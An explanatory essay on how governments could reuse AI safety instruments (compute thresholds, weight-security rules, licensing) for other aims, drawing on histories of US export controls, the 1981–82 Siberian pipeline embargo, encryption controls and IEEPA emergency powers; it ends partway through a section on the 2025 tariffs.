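# Mission Creep in AI Safety Rules: When Governments Reuse Them for Other Aims

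## What mission creep means, and the AI rules it could affect

Mission creep means using an instrument for a purpose other than the one that justified creating it, without a new decision to allow that use. The phrase first appeared in 1993, in newspaper articles about a United Nations peacekeeping mission in Somalia, and writers have since applied it to many other fields, of which AI safety is one of the newest. Since 2023 governments have created or proposed legal instruments meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as misuse, theft of the most capable systems or loss of human control over them. These instruments give officials information and power that they can also use to help a domestic industry, watch people, win concessions from a trading partner or punish a critic. Officials can also apply older laws to AI. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic disabled two of its Claude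 models after a government order that most likely rested on a 2018 export-control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

### Function creep and its limits as a concept

Scholars mostly call mission creep "function creep". Hundreds of publications use the term each year, but nobody had analyzed it in depth before the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined it as a change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and, for that reason, open to dispute. A change is transformative if the new use differs from the old one in kind, not just in scale. "Imperceptibly" is the most important word in the definition, because systems acquire new functions all the time, and people often call that innovation. For Koops,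 creep differs because those involved do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. People who call a change creep are therefore both making an accusation and demanding a debate that has not taken place.

Koops's definition covers data-processing systems, which include a government database of AI training runs but not a license or a statute. Prins, De Vries and colleagues (2011), in *Function creep en privacy*, an issue of a Dutch justice journal, had already applied the term more widely, to laws, policy instruments and programs whose effects differ greatly from what their makers intended, sometimes in another field. They add that such effects can be foreseen. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, governments accepted a loss of privacy in exchange for security measures. So a change counts as mission creep if nobody decided to make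 it, even if people foresaw it and acted in good faith.

Mission creep bypasses the public process that an open amendment goes through. Suppose a parliament creates a register of large training runs for safety reasons and three years later, after hearings, votes to let the competition authority read it. Companies that registered in good faith may feel cheated, but they had a chance to object, and the legislature made the decision. It would be mission creep if the competition authority instead got the register by phoning a colleague.

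Mission creep is harder to identify when a law had several purposes from the start. An official who uses such a law for any of its stated purposes has not departed from it, even if the public heard only about a different one. Drafters can also write a purpose so broadly that almost any use fits it, and then the text alone is rarely enough to establish mission creep.

Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, rejects the idea that mission creep is an exception. *Change as a trace of dominant norms* argues that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing, and that talk of a "proper" purpose hides the question of who defined it. European data protection law includes a purpose limitation, which bars anyone from processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. Kornweitz points out that broad mandates for police and intelligence agencies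 override this rule in the name of national security. The argument is persuasive as a prediction of how officials behave, but it is a weaker case for abandoning the concept of mission creep, because anyone who expects reuse has more reason to write down the original purpose and specify who may change it.

### What the three instruments give the state

A reporting threshold is an amount of computing power above which a developer or data center owner must inform the government. For training runs, it is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites two leading examples: 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that a single Nvidia A100 chip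 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training run at the American threshold would occupy more than half a million of these chips for a week.

The safety argument is that computing power roughly tracks danger. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and some capabilities, such as automated hacking, help attackers as well as defenders. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as an initial filter to help regulators decide which models to examine, and they would leave decisions about safeguards mostly to more precise tests.

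Critics reply that a computing-power threshold gets worse at identifying dangerous models over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways in which a developer can get more capability without crossing the threshold: using more computing power when the model answers questions, deriving a smaller model from a larger one, or fine-tuning, which is extra training that typically takes less than one percent of the original computing power. Heim and Koessler accept much of this and want regulators to update the threshold. This matters for mission creep because a threshold that no longer picks out the dangerous models still reveals who is building what, and at what scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of how states could govern AI through its hardware, warns that such figures could help competitors and rival states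 judge what matching a model would cost. A trade ministry might want them long after the safety regulator has stopped needing them.

A weight-security requirement obliges a developer or data center to protect a model's weights against theft or transfer, which gives the state a standard for inspections. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Executive Order 14110 made companies above its threshold report how they protected their weights. The AI Act, as Heim and Koessler describe it, makes providers above the European threshold secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

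The safety case here is that a thief gets the model without its safeguards, or can soon remove them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one graphics processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights its developer, Meta, had made public. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. The experiment is evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but the harm would depend on the model, and Llama 2 was not very dangerous by today's standards. The word "secure" leaves room for mission creep. An inspector who may ask about locks may go on to ask who holds the keys, which suppliers built the servers, and which country the servers are in. Each answer could also help a government favor domestic firms.

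Licensing goes furthest, because it lets the state refuse permission in advance, whereas most regulation lets people act and then penalizes the harm they do. The same 2024 study accepts that advance permission makes sense for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, which often include catastrophic risks and risks to national security. But the power to refuse also lets the state set conditions. Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that an administration can extract concessions when a model needs only government approval to start earning revenue. Loesel was writing about a reported White House plan to review AI models before their release. The condition might begin as proof that the model will not help to build a cyber weapon and become, under another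 president, "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". This is a forecast, and Loesel's alternative, voluntary testing by a government center, would still give the government information.

### Three forms of reuse, four questions

Information, inspection and refusal lend themselves to different kinds of reuse.

*Reuse of data* means using reported information for a purpose other than the one it was reported for. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports a training run to a safety office, and the tax authority uses the figures to estimate the company's profits.

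*Reuse of permission* means officials trade an approval for something unrelated. For example, a ministry might find nothing wrong with a shipment of chips but withhold the license until the buyer's government lowers its tariff on beef.

*Reuse of authority* means that officials stretch a statute to serve a new purpose. For example, a minister might use a law on guarding data centers against burglars to order a data center to drop a customer.

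A single episode can combine them, and people on opposite sides will describe it differently. Four questions help to sort the facts from the labels:

1. What purpose does the founding text state?
2. What did officials then use the instrument for?
3. Did the law allow that use?
4. Did the safety function gain or suffer?

These questions can have different answers. A use may be mission creep even if a loosely written statute permits it, and an unlawful use may make people safer for a while. The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because suspicion alone can do damage. Kornweitz describes how the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the US data company Palantir. The agency maintained that Palantir had no access to personal data. Although no data had changed hands, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution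 from the Assad government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. A developer or foreign government that expects a safety report to be shared more widely than promised has a similar reason to withhold information.

For this reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which calls its subject a "double-edged sword", recommends writing safeguards into the statute where possible. The safeguards are limits on what regulators may request and from whom, public rulemaking, whistleblower protection and court review.

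### How US export licensing works

Many of the disputes over reuse concern American export controls, which are older than the worry about AI and have their own terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most everyday goods can be exported without a license, but some require one. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or release it to a foreign national. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

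ECRA has several purposes. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers keeping items out of weapons programs and terrorism, preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base and carrying out foreign policy, which expressly includes human rights. Another paragraph ties national security to American leadership in science and manufacturing. The term "AI safety" does not appear, but some of the listed aims, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, overlap with it. Congress also set a condition that is demanding if read literally: officials may use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement.

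BIS usually acts through public rules and lists of restricted companies. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a given export. According to BIS guidance for exporters (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities concerned and the policy officials will use to judge license applications. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaking any other license requirement. The permitted grounds are broad, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to "other activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests".

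These letters are attractive because they are fast. BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before the public rule of October 7 that restricted chip exports to China. The burden is uneven, as a lawyer complained to Export Compliance Daily (2023), because one company may receive a letter while its competitor does not. Because the government does not publish the letters, outsiders cannot easily compare the reason given with how the power is used. A change of purpose made by letter could come very close to what Koops means by "imperceptible".

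Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). Lawyers call this a deemed export. A company in California that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer therefore needs a license if sending the same code to India would require one. The rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

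### Are chip controls safety instruments at all?

If the controls on AI chips were designed for rivalry with China, a president who relaxes them in trade talks may be using them much as intended, which would not be mission creep.

Good evidence supports that reading. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* found that the first Trump administration had used the system primarily to counter technology concerns related to China, including the spread of Huawei's telecommunications equipment. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) goes further and treats "national security" as a vague cover for protecting an American-led economic order from competition. Export controls can also be negotiable. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended controls beyond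 the companies named on its lists, less than two months after issuing it, in response to trade negotiations with China.

Others hold that a control loses its point once a government will trade it for money. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, argue that export controls exist to protect strategic advantages even at a commercial cost, and that a government which gives them up for business must explain whose interests it serves. Their argument concerns security in general, but Anthropic and others make a version specific to AI safety, which Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) lays out. They argue that AI systems may soon build their own successors without human help. If that is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and chip controls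 are the way to slow China. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, took the opposite view, arguing that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and waste the leverage that its dependence on American chips would bring.

Rhodium's estimates suggest that both camps are partly right. If Washington deals with China transactionally and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the US advantage in computing power falls from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold by 2030, or to threefold if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, the 2030 advantage is seventeenfold if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows fast. Enforcement therefore makes a very large difference if Chinese production grows slowly and a modest one if it grows fast, and Huang's prediction is about that growth. Even a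 seventeenfold lead improves safety only if American developers use some of it to proceed more cautiously.

The safety argument, then, depends on the rivalry with China, and the two motives lead to much the same rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that governments cannot yet reliably monitor what exported chips are doing, so they restrict countries and companies instead of dangerous uses. Safety and rivalry are both reasons to withhold chips, and neither by itself justifies releasing them in return for lower tariffs or a payment. Anyone defending such a bargain needs a further argument, either Huang's claim about dependence or the broad words "foreign policy" in ECRA.

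## Cold War export controls: the Siberian pipeline and encryption software

The powers that BIS now exercises over AI chips come from the *Export Control Act of 1949*, which the U.S. Congress passed that February, when shortages worried its members as much as the Soviet Union did. The act let the president prohibit or curtail almost any export for three purposes: to protect the economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials", to further American foreign policy, and to watch over exports that mattered to national security. Foreign policy was therefore a lawful ground for export controls from the beginning, but how much presidents relied on it changed over the next thirty years.

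### From scarce materials to a "flexible tool"

Congress regarded the 1949 controls as temporary but renewed them repeatedly. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) identifies two features that survived every revision. The executive had broad authority to decide what needed a license, and its rules largely escaped public comment and court review. In 1962 Congress extended the controls to goods that could add to a hostile country's "military or economic potential", which allowed something closer to economic warfare. By contrast, the Export Administration Act of 1969 directed officials to weigh security against the benefits of trade. President Nixon, however, preferred to keep the controls as bargaining chips and loosen them when Soviet behavior improved.

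President Carter went further in 1978 by requiring licenses for equipment used to find and produce Soviet oil and gas. Officials called this a "flexible" foreign policy tool. According to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, a set of interagency documents, they approved every application until late 1980, when they revoked the license for a drill-bit plant that the Texas company Dresser was to supply. Until then, the requirement's value lay in the threat of refusal. Later presidents had even more room because they kept the licensing system running under emergency powers whenever the export statute lapsed (Congressional Research Service, 2010).

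American export controls would have little effect if Western Europe sold the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of strategic items that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. Under a 1951 law, the United States could also cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate. But the American list was always longer than the common one, so American companies could not sell some goods that French companies could sell freely.

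The gap between the lists had already caused one pipeline dispute. In 1962 the United States tried to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil line and got NATO to pass an informal resolution. A press article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) describes what followed, drawing on the work of political scientist Angela Stent. West Germany made three steel companies abandon contracts worth $28 million. Britain decided the resolution was not binding, Italy decided it did not cover existing contracts, and both kept selling. The Soviet Union learned to make the pipe itself and finished the line slightly late. "The Germans keep coming back to this," Stent said twenty years later, during the dispute over the Siberian pipeline.

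### The pipeline embargo of 1981–82

The new pipeline was to run about 3,000 miles from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), sets out the disagreement over it. Europeans wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and their engineering companies badly needed the orders. The Reagan administration thought the Soviets could one day threaten to cut off the gas and would spend the earnings, which the Defense Intelligence Agency put at up to $11.1 billion a year, on Western technology. These objections had nothing to do with Poland, and President Reagan raised them with the West German chancellor in April 1981 and with other leaders that July.

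On December 13, 1981, Poland's Communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of the trade union Solidarity. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and on December 29 he announced sanctions that included a halt to licenses for oil and gas equipment. The allies reportedly had five hours' warning (Nephew, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, 2019). European companies were building the compressors that would push gas through the pipeline, but the compressors used rotors designed by General Electric, and the U.S. government now refused GE a license to export $175 million worth of rotors and other parts.

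A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under a General Electric license, so the ban would work only if it covered companies abroad. American officials argued for months about extending it that far. *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), an interagency paper that the CIA has since released, records State Department officials' objections. They called the legal authority over foreign licensees "murky" and reported that the allies saw Poland as an excuse to attack the pipeline. The Treasury feared that European courts would make the controls unenforceable.

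According to Nephew, State Department diplomats offered not to extend the ban if the Europeans restricted credit to the Soviet Union, and they reached an understanding with France that also involved American support for the franc. This is a nearly pure case of reuse of permission, because neither Soviet credit nor the exchange rate of the franc was the stated reason for the ban. The deal collapsed when the Defense Department opposed it and Reagan declined to honor the part about the franc.

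On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licenses. The ban covered existing contracts. The White House directive, *December 30, 1981 Sanctions on Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* (1982), gives a single objective, "to advance reconciliation in Poland". The administration had a legal argument, since American companies had for decades put a clause in their technology licenses that bound the foreign buyer to US export rules. Few Europeans had expected Washington to use the clause against contracts already signed. Europeans also noticed that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

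### The blocking orders

Britain responded under an existing law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. On June 30, the government made an order that named the American rules as damaging to British trade. The order released nobody from a contract, and a minister described it in Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, as an "essential legal preliminary". On August 2, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, announced that he had forbidden four companies to comply with the embargo. In the debate, also recorded in Hansard, Cockfield called the American claim to jurisdiction "repugnant in international law" and said it was inequitable for the United States to ship grain while its allies bore the cost of sanctions. A peer arguing for Clydebank, where one of the four companies worked, pointed out that unemployment in the town was close to 20 percent.

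A 1959 French law let the state requisition a company's services, and France used it on Dresser France, whose American parent had told it to stop work on 21 compressors. According to the chronology in Hardt and Gold, the French ministry ordered Dresser France to fulfill the contract, and a judge in Washington refused Dresser's request to block the American penalties. A freighter then left Le Havre with three compressors aboard, and the Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Italian, British and West German companies also shipped their equipment and received penalties, though by September Washington had narrowed these to oil and gas equipment.

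Britain and France responded with blocking statutes that predated the episode, although Wallerstein and Snyder write that the episode led the two countries to legislate them. Britain had prepared for a dispute over American jurisdiction before this one arose.

Some people still supported the sanctions despite the resistance. Copulos, in *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted the United States to prosecute companies that broke the ban, and saw a major gain in showing leadership. In Congress, members who tried to lift the sanctions faced an amendment that required proof that the Soviet Union was not using forced labor on the projects concerned before the sanctions could be removed. The amendment was about to add yet another purpose to a control that had been announced in support of Solidarity.

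### Lifting the ban without a change in Poland

The National Security Council (1982) discussed a way out of the sanctions on November 9, according to its declassified minutes. George Shultz, the new secretary of state, said that the Soviets would eventually complete the pipeline, and that the sanctions would look like a failure if they were still in place by then. Shultz had negotiated a paper with the allies on trade with the East, which Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, thought was mostly "an agreement to consider an agreement". Weinberger also said that the situation in Poland was getting worse, but those present spent most of the meeting discussing what the United States could get from its allies and which American companies would lose business.

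Reagan lifted the sanctions four days later. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, would tighten controls on strategic goods and would try to align their credit policies. Solidarity's leader, Lech Walesa, had just been released. In an exchange also held by the Reagan Library, reporters asked whether this had prompted the decision, and Reagan said no. The British and French foreign ministers insisted that Washington had acted on its own and that they had given nothing in return.

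The way the sanctions ended is the strongest evidence that the stated reason for them was a pretext. Officials had said they would lift the ban when martial law ended, prisoners went free and the Polish government talked to Solidarity and the Church, but they lifted it in return for an agreement about trade. *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), the White House directive that cancelled the sanctions, maintains that a common economic policy would do more for reconciliation in Poland than the embargo had, and some officials probably believed that any pressure on Moscow helped the Poles. But the administration had wanted to stop the pipeline before Poland declared martial law, and the design of the sanctions suited that aim better than the announced one.

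Whether this was mission creep depends on which purpose one starts from. The statute allowed controls for foreign policy, so a president who used it to press the Soviet Union, or even to stop a pipeline, stayed within its words. But this use departed from the justification given for these particular controls. The change was not imperceptible, in Koops's sense, because the allies saw it at once and said so. The courts never settled whether the ban could lawfully apply to foreign licensees, because it ended first.

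### What the embargo did to the pipeline and to American suppliers

The administration predicted that the embargo would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1982 that a significant delay was unlikely, because the Soviets could combine the turbines Europe had already made with smaller ones of their own. According to Nephew, one government study found that the measures would hurt Western exports more than Soviet imports, and another found that the Soviets needed Western technology so much that they would find the money for it somehow. Shultz claimed some delay but told colleagues that the intelligence agencies disagreed about its extent. Gas was flowing through the pipeline to Western Europe by 1984, the year the Soviets had planned for.

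The embargo gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own 25-megawatt turbines, much as the earlier embargo had led it to make pipe. European companies signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviets in the six months after the dispute, while American exporters found their European customers worried about another embargo. Some buyers began to look for parts and whole systems with no American content.

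In *The Lessons of Reagan's Pipeline Crisis for Competing with China*, Romanow and Inboden (2022) are sympathetic to Reagan's aims but call the policy a failure. They argue that the administration gave up NATO unity, which it could have had, for four other goals it could not reach. They add that a better way to reduce Soviet income appeared in 1985, when Saudi Arabia raised its oil production and the price fell, which helped the allies' economies instead of hurting them.

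### Why CoCom survived

CoCom grew stricter after 1982, which shows that governments do not always stop cooperating with a partner that misuses a control. The Reagan administration had been putting money, staff and diplomatic pressure into the committee, which had become half-dormant in the 1970s. The November 1982 settlement does not explain the change, because Shultz told the National Security Council that improvements to CoCom were already in progress, and Weinberger agreed that the allies had promised nothing new about it.

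It also had better evidence than before. A Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, had given French intelligence Moscow's 1979–1981 list of the Western technology it wanted, with a budget for each target. France, which had requisitioned a factory to defy the pipeline ban, thus supplied some of the best proof that controls on military technology were necessary. The French government had never objected to those controls, and before approving the sale of electronic controls for the pipeline in December 1981, it had the order modified to keep certain computer technologies from the Soviets.

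Washington gave up what the allies had most resented. Romanow and Inboden stress that Shultz cared less about turbines than about placing American nuclear missiles in Europe in 1983, for which he needed the allied governments. In 1985 Congress protected existing contracts from new foreign policy controls and ended license requirements for some less advanced goods going to CoCom countries.

In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced equipment for machining metal. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol, and a 1988 law provided for penalties against the two companies and future violators. The allies then tightened enforcement, out of fear of losing the American market rather than trust in American motives.

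Wallerstein and Snyder deny that the trust came back. They write that the pipeline dispute "poisoned the well" for years, and that the leading allies often failed or refused to distinguish legitimate CoCom aims from Washington's own foreign policy. Afterwards, no other member agreed to intrusive checks on how buyers used sensitive goods, or to require permission for re-exports. Reuse therefore limited cooperation without destroying it. The allies kept cooperating where they shared the purpose and could see the evidence, but refused the parts of the system that would have required them to trust American discretion. Schemes to check where exported AI chips end up would require much the same trust.

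### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software raised the problem of purpose differently, because the government wanted to limit a technology that its own citizens also needed. Until 1996 the State Department listed most encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. That made sense when soldiers and diplomats were nearly the only people who used strong codes. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed them too, but officials generally allowed mass-market programs to be exported only with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers.

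Two agencies wanted strict controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on license applications, did not want unbreakable codes to spread overseas. Its aim was surveillance, but this fit the national security purpose of an arms control law, and government lawyers openly defended it in court. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, instead warned Congress that criminals would use strong encryption to defeat wiretaps. In 1997 he told senators that he favored guaranteed access for investigators in products sold at home as well, although Congress had never given the government power to limit encryption inside the United States.

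The Clinton administration brought the two aims together in autumn 1996, after the failure of the Clipper chip, a government-designed device with a spare key for investigators. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's and gave the Justice Department a say in licensing. For two years, companies could export software with stronger, 56-bit keys if they committed to developing "key recovery", a system that lets someone other than the user obtain the key. Officials were using export permission to obtain a design change that would also help the police.

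In a study requested by Congress, a National Research Council committee reported in 1996 that export controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, since many companies did not want to make one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. The FBI plainly welcomed that kind of pressure. Critics believed that weakening encryption at home had been the real aim all along, but the public record does not show that the NSA's foreign intelligence concern was a cover story. The controls were also decades older than the argument about wiretaps.

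### Bernstein and the end of most controls

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, since anyone could run the code to hide a message. Bernstein's lawyers answered that programmers also read source code, and that he was using it to explain an idea to them.

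Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning they required the state's permission before speaking. Control of encryption was by then moving to the Commerce Department, so in 1997 she ruled on that department's version of the rules, with the same result. An appeals court panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judicial review. Congress had built much the same features into export control in 1949.

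But in 1996 a judge in Washington had upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a disk of encryption code, although he could export the same code printed in a book. The appeals court withdrew the Bernstein ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the judges could decide, the government issued far looser rules. Companies could now sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review, and people who put freely available source code on the internet mainly had to notify the government. Judge Patel dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after officials said they did not plan to enforce the surviving rules against Bernstein's work.

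It is hard to say how much the litigation contributed to the loosening of encryption export controls. The administration had already dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway, and a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free exports. The lawsuit gave the government another reason to change the rules before a higher court could strike them down, but it left no binding precedent.

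Many websites, including one belonging to the NSA, continued to support weak export-grade encryption after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using this encryption and then break it.

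## Emergency economic powers, from asset freezes to tariffs

By the time the Commerce Department took over the regulation of encryption exports in 1996, the export statute had been lapsed for two years. The department's rules rested instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives presidents economic powers once they declare an emergency over a foreign threat. Congress wrote IEEPA to rein presidents in, but it has become their usual emergency law. The Brennan Center for Justice (2021), a policy institute, found that it was the only or main authority for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

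### The wartime law behind IEEPA

IEEPA replaced the peacetime part of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control dealings with enemy powers during the First World War. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) trace how use of the older law expanded in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress. In the 1930s Congress let presidents use the law in peacetime once they had declared a national emergency. After 1945 presidents used it to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and limit foreign investment in American companies. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. He cited two trade laws at the time, and government lawyers invoked the wartime act only when importers sued. A specialized appeals court cautiously accepted the argument in 1975, stressing how limited the surcharge had been.

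By then congressional committees had discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. A 1977 House report, which Chief Justice John Roberts quotes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), complained that successive presidents had used the act's open wording to turn it into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". That description fits mission creep, a phrase first used in 1993.

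Congress responded with two statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must declare an emergency publicly, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could also end one by concurrent resolution, a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. IEEPA, passed a year later, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency over such a threat, the president may block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Congress did more to tighten the conditions for using the power than to narrow the power itself.

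### How the checks weakened

The strongest of these checks, the concurrent resolution, lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant whom the House of Representatives had voted to deport after officials allowed him to stay. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal position only by passing a law, which both chambers must approve and the president must have a chance to veto. The case did not concern emergencies, but the concurrent resolution failed the same test because the president could not veto it. Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. A president who declared an emergency usually wants to keep it, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end one.

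Congress has almost never ended a national emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, only one of which ended by a resolution of Congress. That was the COVID-19 emergency, which did not rest on IEEPA. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress did not try to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023.

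The one-year limit has also proved weak, because the president alone decides on renewal. President Carter declared the first IEEPA emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, yet every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). IEEPA emergencies often last nearly a decade, and some experts call the annual review a formality. A second Iranian emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late.

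Casey and colleagues count 77 emergencies declared under IEEPA by September 1, 2025, of which 46 were still in force. The Brennan Center for Justice, which also includes emergencies under other laws, lists 91, of which about fifty were in force in June 2026. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis printed in The Spokesman-Review. President Trump declared eleven in the first year or so of his second term. He declared another in August 2026 through the executive order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities deemed a security risk to the electrical grid (Willrich, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, 2026). Trump had declared an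 emergency on the same subject in 2020.

### From frozen assets to export controls

Carter's 1979 order froze the Iranian government's property in the United States, and few uses seem closer to what Congress had intended. The threat was foreign and sudden, and the frozen assets gave Carter something to negotiate with.

As part of the settlement that freed the hostages, President Reagan suspended lawsuits that Americans had brought against Iran in American courts. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an early and important test of IEEPA, the Supreme Court conceded that the statute's terms did not authorize the suspension. It upheld the suspension anyway, relying on the "general tenor" of Congress's legislation and on how long Congress had accepted presidents settling such claims. The justices insisted that their decision was narrow.

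Presidents next extended emergency powers to export controls. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired, Reagan kept its rules in force by declaring an emergency in October 1983, and again in March 1984. Later presidents did the same in 1990, twice in 1994 and in 2001. From June 1994 until Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, an emergency order supported the export controls for all but about four months. In a chart prepared for Congress, Casey and Wilhelm (2022) give the expiry of the 1979 act as the reason for these declarations, so the "unusual and extraordinary threat" was largely Congress's failure to renew a law.

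This was a reuse of authority, since a law for foreign crises became the basis of a routine licensing system. It was not much of a scandal, because the controls kept their original purpose and Congress could have objected at any time in two decades. But it accustomed officials and companies to a declared emergency when there was no actual one. Because some controls related to weapons of mass destruction still depend on IEEPA, the 2001 declaration was renewed in August 2025, seven years after the new statute, according to the Brennan Center's list.

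Presidents also widened IEEPA's targets, from foreign governments to drug traffickers, terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. Two emergencies declared under IEEPA bear on AI. President Obama declared the first in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 amended that emergency's rules, although the order's reporting threshold for AI training runs rested on a different law, the Defense Production Act. Biden declared the second emergency in August 2023 to restrict American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, in "countries of concern".

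### The tariffs of 2025

On February 1, 2025, Trump used IEEPA to impose a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, citing the flow of illegal drugs. No president had used IEEPA for a tariff before. On April 2 he declared an emergency over the trade deficit and set duties of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He raised the April duty on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent in less than a week and to 125 percent the next day, bringing the total on most of them to 145 percent.

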